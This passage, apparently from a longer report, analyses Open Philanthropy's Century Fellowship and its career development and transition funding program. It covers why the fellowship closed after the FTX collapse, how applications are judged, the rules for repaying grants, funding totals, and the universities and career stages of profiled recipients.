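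The fellowship's direct cost was therefore only part of what the funder spent on its fellows' ideas. It was also hard to predict where the money would end up. Jeyapragasan built an institution that trained others in AI safety, then turned to a different problem, so his present job does not reflect most of what the grant produced. The fellowship should not get all the credit for the organization either, since he had already built similar programs at Stanford without it.

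The cohort page describes what Lin, Dunn, Ryan, Karbing and Jimenez had done and planned to do. Open Philanthropy expected plans to change, so the page is poor evidence of what they did later. The recorded total may overstate what Open Philanthropy paid, because fellows who took well-paid jobs lost some or all of their base funding. This could apply to Wijk and Clymer, depending on when they took their jobs and what they earned.

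It is unclear whether there was a 2023 cohort. Open Philanthropy accepted applications until September 2023, and its program page refers to "cohorts", which suggests that it chose more fellows. Good Ventures' list has only the 2022 cohort, but its most recent entry is from August 2023, before the deadline.

### FTX's collapse and the higher bar

FTX failed in November 2022, amid evidence that its leaders had misused customers' money. Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but the collapse affected it because the FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of the same kinds of projects. The foundation's grantees now needed money from elsewhere, and many would turn to Open Philanthropy.

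Open Philanthropy had other reasons to be careful. A sharp fall in Meta's share price had reduced the fortune of Open Philanthropy's main donors, although Meta was a smaller part of their holdings than outsiders assumed. The number of people and projects asking for support had also been growing. Holden Karnofsky, one of the organization's two chief executives, announced a pause on most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism. Calls for applications stayed open, but staff stopped evaluating most submissions. Urgent requests, especially small ones, could still go through, and existing grantees would get the money they had been promised.

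The pause ended around the turn of the year. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) described how the organization had chosen a new bar. The heads of its teams ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months, together with some that FTX's funders had made. Karnofsky merged the rankings and divided the grants into tiers. He then calculated how much the organization could spend each year to use up its capital for this work in 20 to 50 years. Assuming investment returns of 5 percent, that came to between 5.5 and 8 percent of the starting capital. He compared this budget with the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

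Open Philanthropy decided to fund any grant in the fourth tier or better, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions, for instance if they took little staff time to investigate. About 40 percent of the dollars it had spent on longtermist work in the previous year and a half would have met the stricter standard, and about 70 percent the looser one. Karnofsky's best estimate was 55 percent, so nearly half of that money would not have gone out under the new rules. He stressed that those grants had not been bad and that he expected total spending to stay level or rise, but the same budget now had to cover more good proposals.

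### Why the fellowship closed

Applications to the Century Fellowship closed on 14 September 2023. Open Philanthropy wrote that in almost all cases it had come to prefer grants that were shorter, tied to specific activities, or both, and that running a separate program for the rare exceptions was an inefficient use of staff time. It attributed the decision mainly to considerations specific to the fellowship, "rather than recent changes in the funding landscape". It still thought grants to early-career people could be highly valuable and said it might reopen the program, but it had no concrete plans to do so.

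There is good evidence for this account. A shortage of money would most likely have closed the program in the winter of 2022, but it accepted applications for more than seven months after Karnofsky announced the new bar. By September 2023, Meta's share price had more than tripled from its low of the previous November. The fellowship also overlapped heavily with other programs. Open Philanthropy automatically forwarded fellowship applications to three of them, and many people who did not get the fellowship received a grant for their particular plans instead. If Open Philanthropy could fund most of the same people through ordinary grants, it had little to gain from keeping a second set of rules and forms.

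The funding downturn probably still played a part. Karnofsky's guidance gave a reason to avoid long commitments, since the bar might rise again and leave Open Philanthropy committed to grants it would no longer choose. The guidance applied to grants in the fifth tier, and nobody outside the organization knows where the fellowship ranked. But the fellowship offered two years of pay with no required plan and a possible two-year renewal, which is the kind of commitment such guidance discourages. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the downturn from the general preference for shorter grants.

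The original case for the fellowship also depended on plentiful money. Bergal and Zabel had justified looking beyond cost-effectiveness partly by "the abundance of funding in the space right now". When money gets scarcer, an hour of staff time is worth fewer dollars, so there is less reason to spend money to save time. In the invented example above, a scholarship beats advising only if an hour is worth more than $500. A funder that had valued its time at $600 an hour might value it at $400 after a shock like FTX's collapse, and advising would then be the better choice. The fellowship was expensive, and because staff had to judge each candidate individually, it may not have saved much time either.

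Spending on similar programs is only a partial test. Open Philanthropy's *Scholarship (Various)* lists $2,426,491 for biosecurity scholarships in 2022 and $352,312 in 2023, a fall of about 85 percent. A higher bar could explain the fall, but so could fewer applicants, shorter degrees, or a large group of 2022 awards that already covered later years. Spending on the early-career program is no clearer. The program awarded $4.8 million in February 2022, and Open Philanthropy reports a total of $6.8 million in career grants to individuals from 2022 to 2024. If that total includes the February awards, less than $2 million remains for the other 34 months or so, but Open Philanthropy does not say whether it does.

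The downturn most likely made flexible two-year grants less attractive but not unaffordable. The funder said only that other considerations were the main ones, which is compatible with this. Open Philanthropy did not publish a comparison of the fellows' results with those of people on shorter grants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2022 cohort influenced the decision. Bergal had expected the team to review the program after it had run for longer, and Open Philanthropy did not mention a review in its closing note. After the deadline, an early-career applicant who wanted Open Philanthropy's support generally had to propose something narrower, such as a degree or a few months of study.

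## 2023 to 2025: a program open to every career stage, and how it judges applications

In late 2023, soon after the Century Fellowship closed, Open Philanthropy widened its early-career funding program and renamed it career development and transition funding (CDTF). Two staff members, Bastian Stern and Asya Bergal, posted the announcement on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. They posted it after a September 2023 question-and-answer session, which appears below it on Bergal's forum profile (sorted newest first), and no later than 19 December, when *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (Hazell, 2023) linked to it.

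The old name could easily put off someone with ten years of work experience, so the program now explicitly welcomed people at any career stage. Examples on Open Philanthropy's program page from soon after the renaming include a former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study AI risk and look for a way to work on it. Another is a computational biologist who needs four months to learn about DNA synthesis screening, which means checking custom DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

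Open Philanthropy also stopped describing the program as mainly a source of money for degrees. Its list of activities now included unpaid internships, independent study, postdocs, professional certificates, online courses, and periods of exploring or changing careers. The funder wrote that it was already paying for such things, and two of the recipients it featured are examples. Cecil Abungu spent a year at two research groups on a 2020 grant, and Robi Rahman had finished a period of part-time self-study on a grant before the program changed its name.

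The renamed program also absorbed Open Philanthropy's separate biosecurity scholarship. The funder said it might split the two again, but they were still combined in 2026. Applicants now filled out one form instead of two, and a single funding total covered AI, engineered pathogens and everything else the program supported.

### The people Hazell wanted

Hazell's post on Open Philanthropy's blog shows the purpose of the wider scope in AI governance. It came partly out of conversations with experts in the field about the kinds of people they lacked, and it describes twelve hypothetical applicants.

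| Background | Work Hazell had in mind |
|---|---|
| Hardware engineer at a leading chip, chip-equipment or cloud company | Hardware-based measures and policies to reduce AI risk |
| Machine learning researcher | Technical governance work, such as evaluations and threat assessments |
| Information security specialist from a major technology company | Protecting advanced AI systems from theft |
| Professional with ten or more years' experience and management skills | Policy work in the US, UK or EU |
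| Washington policy professional with a record of influential changes | AI policy, preferably with both parties |
| Lawyer or legal scholar in technology, antitrust or liability | Legal questions about the most advanced AI |
| US national security expert with experience of treaties | Reports on the security implications of AI |
| Experienced interdisciplinary academic | Founding and leading a university institute on AI governance |
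| Biologist who has worked on biosecurity policy | Threats that combine AI and biotechnology |
| Strong researcher and writer | Journalism about AI's risks and benefits |
| Economist who studies growth | Forecasts of AI's economic effects |
| Technology policy expert with experience of standard-setting | AI safety standards |

Only the writer could easily be a recent graduate. Nearly all the others already have a profession, and the grant would help them apply it to AI, which takes much less time than learning a profession from scratch. An antitrust lawyer, for example, may need only a few months to learn what is distinctive about AI companies. The AI Fellowship instead pays for years of doctoral training in the hope that the student will choose safety research.

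It is unclear whether a grant is the right tool for such people. A senior engineer at Nvidia probably earns several times what a grant for living costs would pay, and might have a family and a mortgage. The program page set no upper limit on grant size, so Open Philanthropy could have offered more, but an experienced professional may care more about having a job afterwards. Hazell seems to have expected that some of these people would not want a grant. The post also invited them to fill in a form that took under five minutes, mainly to find out who these people were, and they might hear about other openings later.

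Hazell did not say how many people of each kind had applied before, so the list is good evidence of what one person at the funder wanted but very little evidence of whom the program attracted. The funder's interest in at least one item may also have changed, since the page listed journalism school as an example at the time of the renaming and no longer does. Coefficient Giving has not explained the removal.

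### What an applicant sends

After the renaming, the proposal and the personal statement could each be up to 500 words long, but Coefficient Giving now limits them to 250 words each. Applicants also send the half-page budget, transcripts and a CV of at most two pages, and answer a few more questions on the form.

Applicants submit one application for all the similar programs they are considering, such as law schools and public policy degrees that would lead to the same kind of government job. They submit separate applications for programs that lead to different careers, such as policy school and a history doctorate, because the funder would be judging each career.

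Staff aim to review a proposal within six weeks. They may ask for more information, consult outside advisers, or hold a short video interview, though many applicants can expect none of these. Applicants who need an earlier answer can request one on the form. An engineer who wants to start studying on 1 September and has to give a month's notice would need to apply by mid-June, or earlier to allow for delays. In May 2026 the funder temporarily began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact.

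The program has no quota. The funder intends to support every application above its bar, so a strong group of candidates in one month should not hurt anyone's chances. The bar can change, as it did after FTX's collapse, and the funder does not publish the level it uses for this program.

The career program also does not publish a scoring scheme. In an online discussion of an Open Philanthropy scholarship for undergraduates, a reader wanted a better way to estimate the odds of success. Stern, who helped run the scholarship, replied that most of its criteria were qualitative and hard to turn into a measure candidates could apply to themselves. The career program's criteria are similar.

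### Four criteria and an invented engineer

In an invented example, a software engineer who has spent five years building fraud-detection systems for a payments company wants to move into testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The engineer asks for $36,000 to study full-time for six months, with $30,000 for living costs and $6,000 for course fees and computing time.

The funder is particularly interested in people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. It doesn't specify what evidence would show this, but an applicant's claim to have worried for years would presumably not be enough. Suppose the engineer has taken an evening course on AI risk and published a criticism of one well-known safety test, explaining how a model could pass it and still be dangerous. The criticism is probably better evidence than a long reading list, because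 it shows the engineer's own thinking and an assessor can judge its quality in a few minutes.

The second criterion is ability, meaning skills that could lead to substantial contributions in the relevant field. The CV and transcripts matter most here. Five years of reliable software work is directly useful for building tests of AI models. The engineer may have mediocre mathematics grades from university eight years ago, but it is unclear how much these would count against someone with a good work record since. Grades must matter far more for a student with no such record.

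A weak application is easiest to recognize by the third criterion, a reasoned plan. The applicant has to explain how the activity leads to a career, and how that career could reduce the risk. "I will study machine learning and then work in AI safety" does neither. In a better plan, the engineer would spend three months on a set curriculum, two months reproducing a published test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and one month applying for jobs at organizations that test models for governments. If such tests find a dangerous ability before release, the developer can add safeguards. Every step could fail, and the funder accepts that plans may be "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", but it wants to see that the applicant has thought critically about them.

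If grants are small, a funder can reasonably accept plans that will probably fail. Suppose one such engineer in three gets a job in the field, so the funder spends $108,000 for each one who does. If half of the successful engineers would have got there without help, each additional person costs $216,000. Both fractions are invented, and Coefficient Giving does not publish its own. The final criterion exists because the share who would have succeeded anyway matters as much as the success rate.

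That criterion is whether the grant would make a difference, the same test the program applies to doctoral students with other funding. A second engineer might be better than the first in every respect, with stronger published work and a clearer plan, but already have six months of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. By its own standard, Open Philanthropy could rightly reject this applicant and accept the weaker one, because the stronger engineer will spend the same six months studying either way.

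A rejection therefore does not always mean the applicant was weak, and the people the program supports are not simply the best of those who applied, because some of the best had other offers. How often this happens depends on how many people apply to several funders at once. In 2023 Bergal, who was then involved in running both the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy's grants, estimated an overlap of around 10 percent between the fund's higher-rated applicants and the people who applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. If that is right, few strong applicants were choosing between the two, although some would have had offers from universities, paid training programs or employers.

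Savings are a harder case. The published criterion mentions only funding that candidates can find or secure, so it isn't clear whether the first engineer would have to disclose $80,000 in savings. Someone with that much could pay for six months of study, so a strict reading of "make a difference" would count against the application. But a rule that penalized savings would favor people who had spent their salaries. It would also overlook the many people who won't risk their savings on a career change but might make one with a grant. The funder has left itself room to judge such cases individually.

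The test can establish that the grant does not replace other money, but it also cannot establish, for any candidate, whether they would have entered the field anyway, perhaps a year later through evening study. Applicants can only guess at that.

### A job in month four

Recipients must report other income after the award, a rule that reflects the same concern about paying for something that would happen anyway. The program page had no such clause soon after the renaming. Open Philanthropy gives the details in its policy on changes to grants, which it describes as a set of defaults with possible exceptions.

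Suppose that the first engineer wins the grant, receives the whole $36,000 at the start, and in month four accepts a full-time job that begins when the month ends. The default for a recipient who takes a full-time position early is to return money in proportion to the time left:

amount to return = grant × months left / months in the grant

Two of the six months remain, so the engineer returns $12,000 and keeps $24,000.

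By then the engineer has spent $20,000 on living costs and, if the courses and computing time had to be paid for early, the full $6,000 on those. That would leave $10,000, which is $2,000 less than the amount due. The policy for study and research grants doesn't distinguish living costs, which the engineer spends month by month, from one-time expenses. An exception would be reasonable, and the engineer would do well to ask for one.

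The Century Fellowship let people who left early keep three extra months of funding, whereas a career grant stops when the recipient starts a job. The difference makes sense, since fellows who left early might have had no job to go to, while a grantee who starts a job has a salary.

For most jobs, the rule gives little reason to delay starting work. The engineer gives up $6,000 of grant money for each month spent working instead of studying, and most software jobs pay more than that. If a small nonprofit paid only $4,500 a month, the engineer would be $1,500 a month poorer during months five and six for having started early. The loss is small and ends with the grant period, but it falls on people who take the kind of low-paid work the program hopes to encourage.

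Temporary work does not end the grant. If the engineer left in month two for a paid three-month research mentorship, Open Philanthropy would by default pause the grant and resume it afterwards, with no extra money. It allows up to six months of such delays in total, or more in exceptional cases. Part-time paid work extends the grant by a week for every 40 hours worked. In the policy's example, someone with a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months, and so loses one month of study. The recipient can make it up by continuing to a seventh month, or stop on time and return $5,000, a sixth of the grant.

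In each of these cases Open Philanthropy pays for the planned hours of work only once. It applies the same rule to grants from other funders. If the engineer won a second grant for the same study, Open Philanthropy would ask for its money back for the overlapping months, unless the other funder confirmed that it meant to add to the first grant rather than duplicate it. A grant for a different purpose would only pause Open Philanthropy's grant.

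Graduate students have separate rules because much of their grant money goes to a university. A student who drops out or finishes early returns the share for the remaining time, as far as the university allows. Temporary withdrawal pauses the grant, and switching to part-time study spreads it over a longer period, perhaps in smaller payments. Students must also report any other award of more than $1,000 for tuition or living costs, including pay for teaching or research assistance, and staff decide what to do case by case. If a longer degree costs more, the student must request the extra money separately, and the funder may refuse.

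All of this relies on recipients reporting their own circumstances. The policy does not mention checks such as requests for payslips or tax records, and a funder that wants to save staff time would have little reason to add them for grants of this size.

### Souly, Rahman and Cai

Coefficient Giving chose four recipients to feature on the program page, and all four have a job or a research career in the field. One is Abungu, and the other three moved into technical or data work.

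Alexandra Souly was automating cloud systems at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot Impact course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The course convinced her that AI safety was urgent, and the grant for her master's degree let her leave Microsoft without worrying about money. The degree went as planned, but during her internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI she switched from value learning, which is about how an AI system could work out what people want, to the safety of language models.

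She has continued to work on that subject at the UK AI Security Institute, where she has helped test leading models before their release. She has also co-written research on whether AI agents can be misused or hijacked, and on how attackers could corrupt the data that models learn from. She now studies signs that models have aims their developers did not intend. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, so two of its grants contributed to this career. The course may have mattered more than the scholarship, because it led her to leave her job as a software engineer at Microsoft, and she might well have had the savings for a one-year degree.

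Robi Rahman trained in chemical engineering and spent three years earning to give (taking a job for its salary and donating much of it). While finishing a master's in data science at Harvard, Rahman received a grant for four months of part-time self-study and internships. None of the work was on AI safety. Rahman built software for WildTrack, a conservation nonprofit, to identify endangered animals, then did research and writing at a Stanford institute for the 2023 edition of its AI Index, an annual report on trends in AI.

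Epoch AI hired Rahman in 2023 as a data scientist to track the algorithms, hardware and investment behind advanced AI, and compiling figures for the AI Index must have been good preparation. Rahman now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had its own retraining project in 2018. The grant was probably small, since it covered four months of part-time work, and both jobs that followed were in the field. But of all the cases, this one is the hardest to credit to the grant, because a data scientist with a Harvard degree had plenty of ways to get an internship. The profile says that the grant removed financial strain but does not estimate what would have happened without it.

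Bryce Cai's startup had helped researchers use tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, without programming. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career, partly using material from 80,000 Hours, and concluded that AI safety was among the most pressing problems he could work on. The grant covered living costs and included a week's visit to Constellation, an AI safety research center.

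When SecureBio offered Cai an internship, the funder let him drop his plan of introductory projects in interpretability and related subjects. At SecureBio he built ABLE, a test of AI agents that drew on his background in computational biology. If the funder had insisted on the original projects, he would have been one of many beginners in interpretability and would not have used the knowledge that few of them had. Approving the change was clearly the right decision, and an easy one because SecureBio had already assessed him and made an offer. A recipient who wants to swap one private reading plan for another gives the funder much less evidence to judge by.

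Cai said that the grant "took a large weight off [his] back", a modest and believable claim. The program page doesn't include anyone who studied for six months, applied for jobs and went back to their old employer, or anyone who is still looking for work.

Souly's and Rahman's grants also predate the renaming. Souly finished a degree and an internship before joining the institute when it was new, and Rahman had finished working on the 2023 AI Index by that spring. Cai's is probably the only one of these grants that came from the program after it widened, and he was not really a later-career applicant. Most of Hazell's twelve profiles don't resemble anyone the funder has featured so far.

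### Seven and a half million dollars

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy record the program's grants as a single running total, which they update from time to time.

| Record | Years covered | Date of update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 2022 to 2024 | November 2024 | $6,412,496 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2022 to 2024 | November 2024 | $6,759,767 |
| Good Ventures | 2022 to 2025 | June 2025 | $7,486,651 |

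The first two rows have the same date but differ by $347,271, so at least one of the pages probably changed again without a new date. Between November 2024 and June 2025 the total rose by either $727,000 or $1.07 million, or roughly $100,000 to $150,000 a month, compared with an average of about $178,000 a month from January 2022 to June 2025. Spending on these grants seems to have held steady or fallen slightly while the funder's AI budget grew quickly. A lag in recording awards could explain some of the difference.

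More seriously, it is unclear whether the total includes the $4.8 million that Open Philanthropy lists for early-career grants in February 2022. If it does, the June 2025 figure leaves only $2.7 million for the following 40 months, or about $800,000 a year. If it doesn't, the program awarded more than $2 million a year on top of the 2022 round.

Open Philanthropy lists about $2.8 million in biosecurity scholarships for 2022 and 2023. Together with the February 2022 grants, these come to $7.61 million. The running total in November 2024 was only $6.4 million, so it cannot include all of them in full. However, another of the funder's pages gives the 2022 scholarship figure as $985,926. With that figure, everything would fit into the total, but only about $244,000 would remain for all other grants in nearly three years, which is very unlikely for a program that was paying for degrees.

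The totals are probably separate, since a grantmaker adding up its own database would not want to count the same award twice. If so, Open Philanthropy committed about $15 million to individuals through the three schemes between 2022 and the middle of 2025. The lowest estimate, which assumes the totals overlap, is about half that.

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy has published the number of grants in the running total. At an average of $30,000, the amount in the policy's example of six months' study, $7.49 million would pay for about 250 grants. At $100,000, closer to the cost of an expensive master's degree with living expenses, it would pay for 75. The real number depends on the mix of short grants and degrees. If it lies between these two, Souly, Rahman and Cai are between 1 and 4 percent of recipients, before allowing for anyone who received two grants.

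Open Philanthropy has not published an acceptance rate for the career program. It gave the number of applicants for four of the five classes of its AI Fellowship, but the career program takes applications continuously and has no classes. An approximate yearly count of applicants would still be easy to produce, and it would be very useful to someone deciding whether to spend a weekend on the form. Without it, candidates can't tell whether the program accepts one person in five or one in fifty, which would call for quite different plans, especially for anyone thinking of resigning first.

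The running total also doesn't separate AI from biosecurity, the two main interests, which have come under the same heading since the merger with the biosecurity scholarship. A reasonable guess is that AI accounts for most of the money, since the funder's AI work has grown much faster, but dividing the total might be hard even with all the records. Cai, for example, applied to work on AI safety, went to a biosecurity organization, and now measures what AI systems can do with biological tools.

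## Who received the grants: age, education and career stage

Neither Open Philanthropy nor its successor, Coefficient Giving, has published a breakdown of career grant recipients by age, university or career stage. Critics often say that Open Philanthropy's grants to individuals go mostly to young people from elite universities. The funder could easily check this, because everyone who applies to the career program sends a CV and academic transcripts. Open Philanthropy lists its career grants from 2022 to 2025 as a single sum of $7,486,651, and it gives earlier totals the same way. The 2021 scholarship recipients reviewed Open Philanthropy's page about their grants before it went online, and the page names none of them. Privacy may explain the missing names, but figures such as the share of recipients over 30 would not identify anyone.

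Only the 53 recipients whom Open Philanthropy chose to profile can be counted: 41 doctoral students in the AI Fellowship, eight Century Fellows, and four people on the career program's page.

### The fellows' universities

Open Philanthropy published biographies of eight Century fellows in its 2022 cohort. Two mention Stanford, two Columbia and two Oxford, and the other two, Ashley Lin's and Isaac Dunn's, mention no university. Three of the fellows had run effective altruism groups at those universities. The biographies don't give ages, but Jack Ryan and Olivia Jimenez had graduated that year and Joshua Clymer had not finished his degree. Dunn had taught for two years and was completing a doctorate, so they were probably in their late twenties. No biography describes a long career in another field.

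The AI Fellowship gives a larger sample. The table shows where the fellows were doing their doctorates, according to Open Philanthropy's profiles of the 2018 class and the next four classes.

| University | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Stanford | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| MIT | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Oxford | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
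| ETH Zurich | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cambridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Toronto, New York University, EPFL (Lausanne) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 7 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 41 |

Of the 41 fellows, 23 (56 percent) were doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford. Eleven studied outside the United States, five of them in the last class. The fellows' first degrees came from a wider range of universities. The 2022 class included graduates of the University of Maryland, Heidelberg and the University of Hong Kong, and earlier fellows had come from IIT Madras and Boston College. Some of the concentration therefore arose in doctoral admissions, before Open Philanthropy saw the students' applications.

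Some of the fellows also shared advisers. Moritz Hardt, then a professor at Berkeley, advised four of the twelve Berkeley fellows. Two of them, Lydia Liu and Smitha Milli, are in Open Philanthropy's 2019 class, and the others won awards in 2020 and 2021. David Krueger advised both Cambridge fellows. According to Open Philanthropy, one of 2020 fellow Dami Choi's two supervisors at Toronto was Chris Maddison, a 2018 fellow. Students in one research group work on similar problems, so a funder interested in those problems will tend to like several of them. They also hear about the same fellowships from each other. The profiles don't show how much each of these factors mattered, but both probably played a part.

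### Why the profiles cannot stand for all recipients

The AI Fellowship was only for current and incoming PhD students, so applicants practically had to be young and academically successful. It did not require them to show need, so a Stanford student with a full stipend and a free choice of topic was a good candidate for the fellowship but would be a poor one for a career grant.

The Century Fellowship also favored people early in their careers, according to Coefficient Giving's page on it. But the backgrounds of eight people chosen for an unusually generous and flexible award are weak evidence about the background of someone who received $20,000 for a professional certificate.

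Coefficient Giving's career program page profiles four grantees, but the funder chose which ones to feature. Robi Rahman and Cecil Abungu studied at Harvard, Alexandra Souly took a master's degree at University College London, and Bryce Cai's profile doesn't name a university. All four had finished a first degree before their grants, and Souly, Cai and Rahman had already worked outside AI safety. They look older and more experienced than most of the Century cohort, though none seems to have been senior.

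Four people would be too few to generalize from even if the funder had drawn them at random. If 30 percent of all recipients had studied somewhere like Harvard, a random group of four would include two or more of them about one time in three. Probably between 100 and 300 recipients have no profile, depending on the average grant size.

### The field that the grants feed

A skew among recipients would be less surprising if the whole field had it. The best comparison for universities is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020 of people doing, or interested in doing, the work it considered most important for the long-term future. Open Philanthropy reports that 61 percent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, as undergraduates or graduate students. The share who had done so as undergraduates was 44 percent, compared with about 15 percent in the 2019 EA Survey,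 a much larger survey of people involved in effective altruism. Among Open Philanthropy's respondents, 39 percent had a doctorate or were working on one.

The survey had a small sample of 217 people, about 90 percent of the 242 whom Open Philanthropy invited. Staff and advisers had picked invitees whose careers they considered especially promising, and they acknowledged that they had probably missed many good people they didn't know. The survey therefore shows whom the funder considered promising in 2020 among the people its network knew. It represents the field poorly but is a useful standard for assessing the grants.

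A larger share of the AI fellows had studied at a top-15 university than the survey's 61 percent. Open Philanthropy made its top-15 list by averaging two published rankings, so the list must include Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Princeton, Chicago, Oxford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. At least 31 of the 41 fellows (76 percent) had studied at one of those eight. Berkeley had more fellows than any other university but is not on the list. Adding it would raise the share to 36 of 41 (88 percent). Of the eight Century Fellows, four had Stanford or Oxford in their biographies and two had Columbia, which may or may not be on the list. Their share is therefore between 50 and 75 percent, a range that includes the survey's 61 percent, although with so few people each fellow changes the figure by 12.5 points.

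The wider effective altruism movement is also young. Of the 2,166 people in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 82 percent were 34 or younger, and their median age when they became involved was 24. If the funder had chosen grant recipients from this group at random, about four in five would have been under 35. The movement's age is therefore enough to explain the recipients' youth, but not their universities, since random selection would have picked far fewer people from the top 15.

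In surveys of AI safety researchers, many respondents are academics and experience is moderate. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. About 68 percent had a PhD or were doing one, 71 percent worked in academia, and respondents had spent an average of 4.4 years in the field. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities in AI reliability and security covered 53 specialists, about half of them in academic positions and over a quarter in industry research. The most common level of experience was 5 to 10 years, followed by 3 to 5.

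The two experience figures measure different things. Bo and colleagues asked about years in AI safety and ethics, while the 2025 survey asked about years in a person's main area of expertise, which for most was machine learning or computer science. Neither figure shows age, since a person with four years in AI safety could be 26 or 56. The field's growth also lowers average experience in AI safety. If the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, at least 700 of the 2025 workers, or 64 percent, had joined within the previous three years.

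Both samples probably overstate experience and academic training. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the attendees of an academic conference and looked for people with at least one published paper or a senior position, so someone who had just finished six months of private study would rarely have qualified. More than 90 percent of their respondents were in North America or Europe.

Career grants pay for entry into a field, so recipients should have less experience in it than the people already there, whatever their age. It is impossible to tell from these surveys whether recipients are also younger than other newcomers. The AI fellows came from a narrower set of universities than the people on Open Philanthropy's own list of promising people, but there is no comparable information for the career program.

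### How a skew could arise

The program's design partly explains recipients' ages and education. Until late 2023 it was for early-career people and paid mainly for graduate study. Those seeking funding for a degree also needed a university's offer, so admissions committees did much of the selecting, and people who want a degree are mostly in their twenties.

The application still suits recent graduates best. Even professors planning a sabbatical have to send transcripts, while experienced engineers have to fit their best evidence, such as how well a difficult project went, into a short CV and personal statement. Reviewers with little else to read will naturally give more weight to a well-known university or employer, and the Century Fellowship made this more likely by focusing on the person instead of the plan.

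The funder's outreach also influenced who applied. The capacity building team supported student groups, and in 2022 Claire Zabel expected it to do more work with undergraduates and high-school students. The Century Fellowship listed leading student groups "at top universities" as an example of a suitable project, which is roughly what Kuhan Jeyapragasan did around Harvard and MIT. Members of such groups hear about career grants early, know people who have won them, and can show months of engagement with the risks, whereas an equally able nurse or civil engineer would have to find the program alone.

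Pay discourages senior people. A new graduate who could otherwise earn $60,000 a year loses no income by accepting a $30,000 grant for six months. A software manager earning $220,000 a year would give up $80,000, and matching that salary for six months would cost the funder $110,000, nearly as much as four grants to new graduates. If the manager needs only two months to learn what is distinctive about AI safety, matching the salary would cost about $37,000, which is close to the cost of the graduate's grant. The program's rules would allow this, but it is unknown whether the funder has ever made such a grant.

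All of these causes affect who applies as well as whom the funder prefers, and the profiles show only the result of both. The relation between them is simple:

odds among recipients = odds among applicants × (success rate of top-university applicants / success rate of the others)

AI fellows who had studied at one of the eight universities above outnumber the rest by 31 to 10, or about three to one. If half of all applicants had studied at one of those universities, they succeeded about three times as often as the others. If three-quarters had, the two groups did about equally well, and the funder showed no preference. Open Philanthropy published the number of applicants for most classes, but not where they had studied.

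Prestigious universities select for some of the same abilities as the funder, so their students may have sent better research. Even a threefold difference in success rates therefore wouldn't show that reviewers favored prestigious universities. Testing for that preference would require comparing applicants whose work was equally good, or having reviewers score applications with the universities removed. Open Philanthropy has not described doing either.

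### Choosing people by early promise

The usual argument for backing young people is that they have longer careers ahead of them. Someone who enters the field at 22 might work in it for 40 years, and someone who enters at 45 for 20. Young people are also cheaper to support, and they lose less if the attempt fails, since a new graduate can spend six months on AI safety and then take an ordinary software job.

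Zabel thought that even among her team's grants that were worth making, the best tenth had at least ten times the impact per dollar of the worst tenth. Such large differences strengthen the case for making many small grants. If people differ as much, a funder should look hard for the few exceptional ones and accept that many of the others will achieve little. Talent in mathematics and programming often shows early, so a funder can look for it among students.

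The AI Fellowship's record partly supports this. Dan Hendrycks, a Berkeley student in the 2020 class, went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety, where Clymer later worked. But Aidan Gomez, an Oxford student in the 2019 class, co-founded Cohere, a company that develops and sells language models. The funder was right about the ability of both, but it had much less evidence about how they would use it, which good grades don't help predict.

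The argument from career length assumes that a newcomer can start being useful soon and go on for decades. In late 2025, MATS, a mentoring program for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. An organization without spare supervisors hires only people who can already work independently, even when it has money for more staff. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, after that period has ended.

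If MATS is right, funding another promising beginner adds to the queue for the same few mentors, while one experienced research manager could make room for several beginners. MATS mainly trains junior researchers, so it had little reason to invent a shortage of senior ones, although it also presents programs like its own as part of the solution. Its conclusions are impressions from interviews, mostly about technical work, and the interviewees' forecasts may be wrong. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covered 59 people in February 2026, similarly argues in one passage that recruiting experienced people who can found and lead organizations is much more important than recruiting juniors, partly because experienced recruits would bring experienced colleagues with them.

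The employers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and less on credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, too, graduates of top universities did not seem to be rated higher on average than others already in the funder's network. Advisers weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, and these graduates' share of the total weight was about the same as their share of respondents. The evidence is limited because a few very large weights could dominate the total, and people without a famous degree may have needed to be better to get an invitation.

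Funders who rely on personal references instead of credentials may end up with an even narrower group. A graduate in Manila or Lagos can send a transcript to a stranger, but getting a recommendation from a well-known safety researcher requires having met one. Work samples avoid the problems with both credentials and references, but someone competent has to read them, and a short-staffed team has little time for that.

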